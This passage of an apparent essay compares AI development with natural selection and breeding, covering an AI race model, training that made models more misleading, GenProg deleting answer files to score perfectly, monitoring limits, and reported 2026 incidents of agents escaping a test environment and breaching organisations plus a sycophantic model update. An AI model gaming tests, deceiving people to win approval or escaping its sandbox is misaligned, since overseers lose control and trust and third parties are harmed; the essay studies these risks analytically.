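5. A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI succeeds.

The number $e$ measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much capability matters. When $\mu$ is small, a team can overtake most of its rivals by cutting corners.

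Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if this formula gives more than 1.

Suppose five teams all begin with complete safety, with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$. Each has a 20% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002$. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and the others do the same.

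Their chances of winning are then equal again, but winning is worth less because the winning AI is more likely to fail. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.4. At that point, a team that cut another 0.01 would gain $0.005 \times 0.4 = 0.002$, which only equals what it would lose from the lower safety. The probability of disaster is now 60%. Each team still has a 20% chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08.

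Two teams in the same situation would keep complete safety. Each would have a 50% chance of winning, so its gain and its loss from cutting safety by 0.01 would both be 0.005.

### How rivals and information change the danger

The results also depend on what the teams know. The probabilities of disaster below come from the model's formulas, again with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
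|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak. With five teams and the same values of $\mu$ and $e$, a team of capability 2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team of capability 1 chooses 0.2.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just below 0.2, and would prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team would have to abandon all precautions to catch up, and its AI would be certain to fail. The leader therefore won't choose a safety level above 0.3. Adding teams reduces safety further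 because the average lead shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

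In this model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk of disaster, unless the risk is already zero. If five teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and $\mu$ is 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest running joint projects, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also warn that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build trust.

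These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows development and that a single race decides everything, and it leaves out the customers, courts and regulators that made flying safer. Unlike evolutionary suicide, the process it describes usually stops with safety at a low but stable level. Safety falls to zero only as capability stops mattering. But stability is little reassurance if the race happens only once and safety settles at a level that leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

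### Training AI to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) come close to testing Cowen's suggestion that AI systems will change to please people. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

A model wrote two versions of each text. Another language model simulated twenty people with different personal profiles, who each chose the version they preferred. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the first model to write more like the version that won the most votes. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and articles. They used another model, GPT-4o, to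 check the texts for falsehoods and other harmful content.

These are the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
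| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. Although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

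The published summary makes the effect sound larger. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is correct for Qwen, but the rise was from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

Deception also did not rise consistently with success. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches from 0.9% to 1.4% but increased its share of wins by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

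The simulated customers never received a product, so they could not punish a dishonest seller as real customers can, by returning the product, complaining or warning others. El and Zou also checked one result with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that the training also made the model more persuasive to people, at least for sales. But the participants, too, judged only the text, so the check does not show whether misleading pitches would keep winning once buyers found out.

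El and Zou describe a "race to the bottom", but they trained each model for only one round, so rivals did not repeatedly adapt to one another. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding popularity can make a model less honest, and that pleasing people is therefore a poor substitute for serving them. It provides no evidence that AI systems would begin to seek power.

### Can competitors bargain their way out?

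Unlike bacteria, companies can notice that they are all about to lose and agree to stop. The race model shows why they might want to. If all five teams in the earlier example promised complete safety, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.20.

It also shows why promises may fail. If one team promised complete safety while its four rivals stayed at 0.4, it would win only about 3% of the time, and the probability of disaster would fall only from 60% to 58%. Even if all five teams made the promise, each could still gain 0.005 and lose 0.002 by secretly cutting its safety by 0.01. To remove the temptation, the teams would need a way to detect such cuts and an expected penalty of at least 0.003 for each one.

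In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A team in the model would do the same if it expected its rivals to carry on. Competitive pressure does not always prevent a pause, however, since OpenAI paused some of its own training later that year after safety incidents.

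Staff called for joint pacing in July, and company heads followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match that commitment. Outside evaluators could help detect broken promises, which would give each company better grounds for trusting its rivals to keep theirs.

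Later in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor may discover that a company has cut its precautions, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not penalize the company for doing so.

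Competition between companies differs in kind from natural selection because companies can bargain. Organisms can evolve ways to suppress cheaters, but only if a suitable mutation happens to arise in time. Companies can foresee a disaster and set up inspections and penalties before it occurs. By early October 2026, AI companies had publicly recognized the trap and begun to arrange inspections, but they had not bound themselves to a common pace. Governments could impose penalties, as they do in nuclear power, but each can directly penalize only the developers within its reach, so competing countries would need their own agreement.

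## What changes when people choose what is selected?

Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on a comparison between AI developers and animal breeders. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, but people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient.

### The argument from domestication

Dogs differ in temperament, and puppies tend to take after their parents. When a dog attacks people, its owners often kill it or stop it from breeding, so aggressive dogs leave fewer puppies. This meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential fitness, but the trait that spreads is meekness. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't show that the successful variants will be selfish.

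Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems undergo selection, but his conclusion fits only the narrower kind, in which nobody chooses what is selected. An animal that protects itself and gathers resources nearly always leaves more descendants in the wild, but on a farm it leaves more only if the farmer wants such animals.

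Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems fully domesticated so far. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself. The company could also discard a model that seemed deceptive or power-seeking, so such traits should normally be a disadvantage.

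Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and breeds such as the American Bully XL can endanger even their owners. An army that kept only its most lethal AI weapons would completely control their reproduction, so the weapons would be domesticated in the same sense as a guide dog. The argument therefore addresses only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems become selfish although nobody selects them for selfishness.

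The argument also doesn't depend on AI remaining under human control. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI able to redesign itself would probably plan its own improvements, so the process would still not be blind. That might be very bad for people, but natural selection would not be the cause.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a way to compare such cases in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He describes a range from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. Because a population can be close to the paradigm in one respect and far from it in another, he pictures a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions.

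In a paradigm case of natural selection, new variants are plentiful, and copying is accurate but not perfect. Small changes in an organism usually have small effects on its success, and success depends more on the organism's own features than on luck. Boudry and Friederich give several marginal cases. Most computer viruses copy themselves but do not mutate, so there are no new variants to select among. Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to identify when one reproduces.

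AI development differs from the paradigm in several ways:

| Feature | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction without anyone choosing | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

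Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row. People can direct evolution by designing the variants, but choosing among them is enough. A dog breeder can't influence which mutations arise in a litter but can breed only from the gentlest puppies.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding programs rewrite themselves, a machine writes the variants while people still set the main criterion for selection. The system picks a program from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests whether that version works and does something interesting. The new programs can also become better at rewriting programs. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the system chooses which programs to rewrite largely by their scores on coding tests that people designed, though some researchers see the system as a step towards evolution without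 human control.

He is right that this is breeding, but people's role in it has shrunk to writing tests in advance. A dog breeder looking over a litter may notice a fault she had never thought to check for, while an automatic test detects only what it was written to detect.

Godfrey-Smith's scale measures how closely a process resembles evolution in the wild. AI development is near the marginal end, but we can't infer from this how quickly it works or how much damage it can do.

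### Can breeders lose control by selecting for intelligence?

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. They accept that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution and, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely. But they doubt that the control would last.

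Their main objection is that breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because people are cleverer. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence should make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

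Boudry replies that greater ability does not bring a desire to dominate. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a weak test because skill at chess is useless for getting out of a computer. The abilities that matter for control include persuading people, writing software and finding security flaws, and developers now select for some of these directly. Also, Boudry's reply is about what an AI would want, while the objection is about what it would be able to do, so both could be right. An AI with no wish to dominate anyone could still be hard to stop if it pursued an ordinary task in a harmful way.

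A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay raises a more relevant case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This fits Boudry's view that such systems have no drive for power. It also supports the objection, because people had selected for the skill that let the agents get past the barriers around them.

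The objection overstates the difference from animals in one respect. Breeders have long selected dogs for tameness, which affects control as much as any trait can. AI developers can likewise select for obedience as well as intelligence. But the two may conflict. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. For example, an AI agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control, but a customer in a hurry will prefer one that asks less often.

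An intelligent AI might also work out what its makers want and hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so hiding cannot explain how the selfishness arose. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, because training could produce a dangerous trait instead.

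Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception lowers a model's chance of having successors. But retraining works only against deception the company detects. Müller and colleagues point out that testers who judge a complex system by its outward behaviour may miss rare failures.

### Thousands of breeders

Some developers release models with open weights, meaning they publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can copy and alter the model. Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control over copying, which these models lack. Users, hobbyists and competitors all keep the versions that suit them, which Müller and colleagues think is more like an ecosystem than a farm.

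Boudry replies that breeding has rarely been centralized. Thousands of people produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages, often without any plan. They wanted different things, so they bred many kinds of dogs. He argues that having many selectors should therefore make AI systems less likely to all develop into one selfish type.

This argument is convincing for traits on which people disagree, but less so for traits that nearly everyone wants, such as speed or skill at coding, because a thousand breeders who agree will select in the same direction as one. It also doesn't account for harm that the selectors don't bear themselves. If a thousand users each pick a version that is slightly better for them and slightly worse for everyone else, they have a commons problem, even though people made every choice. And unlike a breeder, who can stop breeding from a dangerous line of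 dogs, a developer can't take back parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.

The dispute is partly about when breeding by thousands of breeders becomes an ecosystem, and neither side has offered a way to measure this. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in a letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how readily a deployed AI system could evolve, based on the model's own abilities and the whole system built around it.

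People who use a model after its release may also undo the earlier selection. A company might select for docility, but a social media platform that adopts the model might then select for posts that hold people's attention, and criminals might select for skill at breaking into computers. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish traits could return in this way. Boudry accepts that the resulting models may do harm, but compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He attributes the harm to people who want profit or want to attack someone, and thinks that calling the model selfish adds nothing to the explanation.

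Müller and colleagues also ask who was really in control when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating substance. Boudry and Friederich had already answered a similar question about cocker spaniels. People's liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why spaniels were bred to have them, and the spaniel itself is not selfish. The idea that a spaniel's genes trick people into copying them by producing floppy ears is true as a metaphor, but it isn't needed as an explanation.

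Boudry's replies work well against the claim that AI is undergoing blind natural selection, but they make harmful outcomes sound more deliberate than they often are. A platform that selects for attention may not intend any harm, unlike a criminal who wants a model that can break into banks. El and Zou, for example, selected only for popularity, and most of the models they trained also became less accurate.

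Darwin called this middle ground "unconscious selection", and he called planned breeding "methodical selection". In unconscious selection, people control which animals reproduce by favouring some over others, but they do not intend or foresee how the breed will change.

### Hens that harm their cage-mates

Egg farming is a well-measured example. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs can end up with fewer eggs, because hens live in groups and a hen can outproduce the others by pecking at them. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive. They pull feathers from other hens and sometimes kill and eat them.

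Suppose, for example, that peaceful hens in a cage of nine each lay 250 eggs a year. A hen that pecks gets more food and so lays 10 more eggs, but each of her eight cage-mates lays 4 fewer.

| Peckers in the cage | Eggs from each pecker | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Eggs from the whole cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 | 2,250 |
| 1 | 260 | 246 | 2,228 |
| 5 | 244 | 230 | 2,140 |
| 9 | 228 | – | 2,052 |

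In every mixed cage, the peckers lay 14 more eggs than the peaceful hens, so a farmer who picks the individual hens that lay the most will always pick peckers. After enough generations, all the hens peck, and each lays 22 fewer eggs than the peaceful hens did at the start. A farmer who compares whole cages will instead pick those with the fewest peckers.

Geneticists describe the difference by adding up a hen's effects:

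$$T = D + (n - 1)S$$

Here $D$ is the effect of a hen's genes on her own output, $S$ is their effect on each cage-mate's output, and $n$ is the number of hens in the cage. For pecking, $D$ is 10 and $S$ is −4, so the total effect, $T$, is $10 + 8 \times (-4) = -22$. A hen's egg record includes her $D$ but not the harm she does to others. The same omission ruined the bacteria in the enzyme example, but here a person does the selecting.

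In an experiment that began in 1982, the geneticist William Muir grouped hens by father, housed each family together, and selected or rejected it as a whole (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments, notes that each cage held nine birds and that the final death rate was similar to that of unselected hens living alone.

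The unselected hens in that comparison had cages to themselves, so it can't rule out that better care over the years explains part of the fall. A later trial put different lines of hens in the same kind of communal cage. Poultry World's *Breeding gentler layers maintain production* gives annual death rates of 20% for the line selected for gentleness, 54% for a control line and 89% for a commercial line. The gentler hens also laid more eggs than the others in these cages. Their death rate was higher than the 8.8% in Muir's experiment, so the exact figure varies with the circumstances, but it was still far lower than in the other lines.

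It is harder to say how much of the violence in commercial hens comes from selecting the best individuals. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of breeding raised egg production in the commercial Dekalb XL line, while deaths from pecking and related injuries rose about tenfold among birds with untrimmed beaks. But *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites studies in which selection for heavier young birds reduced aggression, and in which hens that used their feed efficiently were less aggressive.

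*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports a more direct test, in which researchers bred two lines of Japanese quail for higher body weight and limited their food so that the birds had to compete for it. In one line, the researchers considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, while in the other they also counted the effect on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the line chosen for total effect had gained about half a gram per round. The line chosen for own weight had not become heavier, and more of its birds were dying. The breeders had complete control and a sensible goal, but in this second line they failed to get even the trait they were selecting for, because the harm to cage-mates cancelled the gains from each bird's own genes.

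Keeping relatives together helps here for the same reason that kinship protected cooperation among the bacteria. When a bird that pecks others is housed with its relatives, they peck it too, so its own measured performance reflects the damage. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, compared birds housed with relatives and birds housed at random. Weight increased about ten times as fast in the family groups, and 6.6% of the birds died, compared with 8.5% in the random groups. They also calculated that a breeder could get nearly the best possible result by giving group performance 20% of the weight in each decision and individual performance the rest.

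These flocks did not die out. The hens meet the conditions that variants compete and that some gain by damaging a base they all share, but farmers intervened before any collapse, often by trimming the birds' beaks. Trimming reduces injuries but doesn't change how the hens are bred. Muir measured the success of groups instead of individual hens, which removed the reward for harming others. Developers who test AI agents one at a time miss the harm each does to the rest, just as farmers do when they record each hen's eggs separately.

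### A perfect score for a broken program

Measuring the whole group does not help if the measure is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects examples from researchers who evolve computer programs. One involves GenProg, which repairs faulty software. It makes many altered versions of a program, tests them, and produces the next generation from those with the best scores.

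In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files on the same computer. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but the researchers found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files. The test then had nothing to compare the output with, so it gave perfect scores to that program and to competing programs.

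GenProg produced a program that deleted files, although it had no understanding of tests and nobody involved wanted that result. The population was fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because the researchers faced no market pressure and had complete control over which programs reproduced. Lehman and colleagues were collecting surprising stories, so the case can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, but it shows that they can happen under ideal control.

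The score improved while the software stayed broken, as in the earlier example of a program that printed the expected test answers. Scoring whole groups of programs would not have helped, because every program received full marks.

People who control reproduction can choose an objective and the level at which they measure it. Nobody makes either choice in the wild. But choosing the level requires authority over the whole group. Muir could reject an entire family of hens because he controlled all the cages, whereas no AI company can decide which of its rivals' models survive. Controlling reproduction also doesn't guarantee that a measure captures what people want. GenProg's users became suspicious when programs suddenly got perfect scores, and they found that their measure didn't capture what they wanted. They could still throw the programs away.

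## Can monitoring stop the process in time?

Natural selection cannot look ahead or stop itself. People can do both, so when they are watching, something may correct the process before it is too late. To prevent a collapse, they have to complete four steps:

1. Measure a quantity that reflects the danger.
2. Notice when it changes.
3. Decide to intervene.
4. Act strongly enough, before the damage passes the threshold.

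Failure at any one of the four steps can lead to the loss of the population. If each step independently had a 90% chance of success, all four would succeed about 66% of the time.

### What a monitor could see

In the model of bacteria that share an enzyme, some obvious measurements give no warning. Each successful mutant outgrows its neighbours by the same 0.05, so a record of which variants are winning looks the same early in the decline as near the end. The population's growth rate also returns to zero after every replacement. Density falls, but a monitor who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether a density of 1.5 is safe.

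It is more informative to see how quickly the population recovers from a small disturbance. Suppose an accident kills a few of the bacteria. The population then grows back towards its stable density, $N$, and the gap closes at the rate

$$N(2N - 2X)$$

where $X$ is the average contribution.

| Contribution of every individual | Stable density | Rate of recovery | Time to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
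| 2 | 3.58 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | does not recover |

Recovery slows because the stable density and the fatal density move closer together. The population grows at densities between the two, but its growth rate is zero at both. As the gap narrows, growth within it weakens, so the population takes longer to recover. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

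As contributions fall from 2 to 1.1, population density drops by 58% and the rate at which the population recovers from a disturbance drops by 89%. A monitor would also have time to respond, because each new mutant takes about 184 units of time to rise from 1% to 99% of the population. That is long enough to disturb the population and measure its recovery dozens of times.

### Slower recovery in yeast

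In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) looked for this slowing in baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell and share the resulting sugar, so a sparse population grows poorly. Each day, the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest, so heavier dilution had the same effect as a higher death rate. Populations that started dense enough survived dilutions of up to about 1 in 1,600, but every population collapsed at higher dilutions.

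The researchers then followed at least 46 copies of the population for five days. Random fluctuations in density, relative to the average, were more than four times as large near the threshold as far from it. They also typically lasted more than a week near the threshold, up from less than two days. In a separate test, the researchers added salt for one day. Populations at low dilutions recovered, while those at higher dilutions died out.

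These populations contained no cheaters. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, added a strain of yeast that consumes the shared sugar without helping to produce it. As they increased the dilution, the number of producers rose and peaked close to the point of collapse, because heavier dilution reduced the number of cheaters and left the producers with less competition. Anyone counting only the producers would have thought they were doing well.

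Some of the earlier warning signs also failed. Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant slowing of recovery only when they analysed the two strains together, not when they looked at either alone. At a dilution of 1 in 1,333, about 83% of a disturbance remained after a day, so it took nearly four days to halve. Near the collapse, the proportion remaining approached 100%. One simple indicator still worked, since variation between copies of the population increased for each strain separately.

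Both experiments are good evidence that slowing can precede a real collapse. But in both, the researchers, not evolution, pushed the populations towards the threshold by diluting them. They also had dozens of replicate populations to compare. Dai and colleagues warn that detecting the slowing in a single population requires long observation, which is often difficult outside a laboratory. *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries* adds that the indicators do not always rise before an abrupt change. Recovery can also slow when no collapse is coming.

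### Is there a comparable warning sign for AI?

No comparable quantity is known for AI. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* applies the idea of critical slowing down to cooperation among connected individuals, a setting closer to a market than a flask of yeast is. But measuring recovery requires a fairly steady state for the system to return to, and the capabilities and uses of AI change every few months. It also requires knowing which quantity is at risk. The thresholds that Rana and Singh propose would show whether an AI system could evolve, not how close a society was to losing control.

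People could still measure some kinds of recovery. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI tools for a week each year and record how long its doctors took to return to their earlier standard. If that time kept growing, the hospital would know it was becoming more dependent on the tools, but not whether a threshold existed or how near it was.

### How Canada lost the northern cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador shows that a population can collapse even when it is carefully monitored. Foreign trawlers greatly increased the catch in the 1960s. It peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to about 140,000 tonnes by 1978. In 1977, Canada extended its control of fishing to 200 nautical miles from the coast and reduced other countries' share.

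A single government could now limit most of the catch, which largely removed one obstacle to solving a commons problem. The government also employed scientists to estimate the stock and recommend a safe limit each year. It had far more control over the fishery than any government has over AI development worldwide.

The first weakness was in the measurements. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, describes how they and other scientists at Canada's fisheries department estimated the stock from two sources. Commercial trawlers reported how much they caught for a given amount of fishing, and research ships surveyed the stock. The trawlers' catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but the surveys always suggested a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two,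 with no good reason for weighting them equally.

Catch rates rose partly because fleets became more efficient. The cod's distribution may also have hidden the decline. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of survey hauls that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, but the share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Trawlers that found the remaining dense shoals could therefore keep filling their nets while most of the area emptied.

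Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) count the misleading catch rates among the main reasons scientists overestimated the stock. The inflated estimates encouraged the industry to build too many boats and the government to set catch limits too high. But not everyone accepts this explanation. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* notes that researchers have not checked all the supposed lessons of the cod collapse against the data, and re-estimates the historical population to test this one.

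Some people noticed the problem early. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that George Winters, a senior scientist in the department, argued in 1986 that it had been overestimating the stock since 1977 by relying too heavily on trawler data. University researchers working for Newfoundland's inshore fishers reached the same conclusion. The department's scientific advisory committee agreed that past estimates had been too high, but said the uncertainty was not unusual and repeated its forecast of growth.

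The 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier ones had. The department's scientists already suspected that cold water had made the 1984 and 1985 survey estimates too low, so they accepted the new figure. Hutchings and colleagues say no cod stock could have grown so much in one year. The 1987 assessment put the stock of fish aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990, the scientists had concluded that the 1986 stock was about 60% as large as the 1987 assessment had indicated.

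Better estimates did not lead to a safe decision. In early 1989, the scientists calculated that the department's own conservation target implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes that year. The government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which it expected to keep the stock at about the same size. In 1990, the scientific advisers listed three options for 1991. The lowest, 100,000 tonnes, matched the conservation target, but they advised that there was no need to meet the target in 1991, so the committee of officials and industry representatives never considered that option. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes.

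When the government finally acted, in July 1992, it banned commercial fishing for northern cod altogether. The weight of spawning fish had fallen nearly a hundredfold. The ban put 30,000 people out of work, according to Owens, in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*

The government expected the ban to last two years. Its forecast required the spawning stock to more than double every year and grow over sixfold by 1994, but published studies suggested growth of 9% to 19% a year. At those rates, a sixfold increase would take 10 to 21 years. The government reopened the fishery in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* reports that the government has since raised the limit to 59,000 tonnes, after an assessment placed the stock in the healthy zone for the first time since 1992.

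The cod did not go extinct, and their collapse was caused by fishing rather than their own evolution. It resembles the model in which consumers harvest their food supply until it fails. Earlier action could probably have prevented it. *High cod catches could have been sustained in Eastern Canada for decades* (2021) uses a model covering five centuries of catches, which suggests that boats could have kept catching about 200,000 tonnes a year if the authorities had let the stock rebuild in the 1980s.

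In the bacterial model, a monitor that acts later has to raise contributions further. Suppose contributions have fallen to 0.9 and the density is already down to 0.6. Raising everyone's contribution to 1.1 would have sustained a denser population, but at that level any population with a density below 0.7 dies out. The monitor would now have to raise contributions above about 1.23. Once density falls below 0.25, no level of contribution can save the population, because each extra unit of enzyme harms the bacteria more than it helps them.

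### How quickly have AI companies noticed problems?

AI companies have noticed some problems within days and others only after months.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it or responded |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | Released by 25 April 2025 | Began withdrawing it on 28 April |
| OpenAI agents' access to a Medicare portal | June 2026 | Learned of it in August |
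| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Recognized its agents' likely role on 20 July |
| Contact with an outside chatbot during an OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | Announced a wider pause by 25 September |

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update quickly, but it had some evidence of the problem before the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in the company's tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. As with the cod, two sources of evidence disagreed, and the people in charge relied too much on the more encouraging one.

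Hugging Face noticed the attack on it before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press reports. OpenAI took much longer to notice the access to the portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during faulty security tests, some of which dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Three months or more could therefore have passed between a breach and its disclosure.

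These delays are much shorter than the decade or so Canada took to correct its estimate of the cod stock. But AI agents can do a great deal in nine days, and the comparison includes only incidents that someone found. If others remain undiscovered, the typical delay is longer than in these cases.

Break-ins are also easier to notice than the slow harms described earlier, because each has a date and a victim who may complain. When companies gradually cut their safety testing, or institutions hand over a few more decisions to AI each year, there is no single event to notice. Companies could become very good at detecting break-ins and still miss a steady loss of human influence.

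### Rare failures and outward behaviour

Developers test AI systems mainly by giving them tasks and observing what they do. Müller and colleagues call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. They expect it to become unavoidable as systems grow more complex, even though it can miss rare catastrophic failures.

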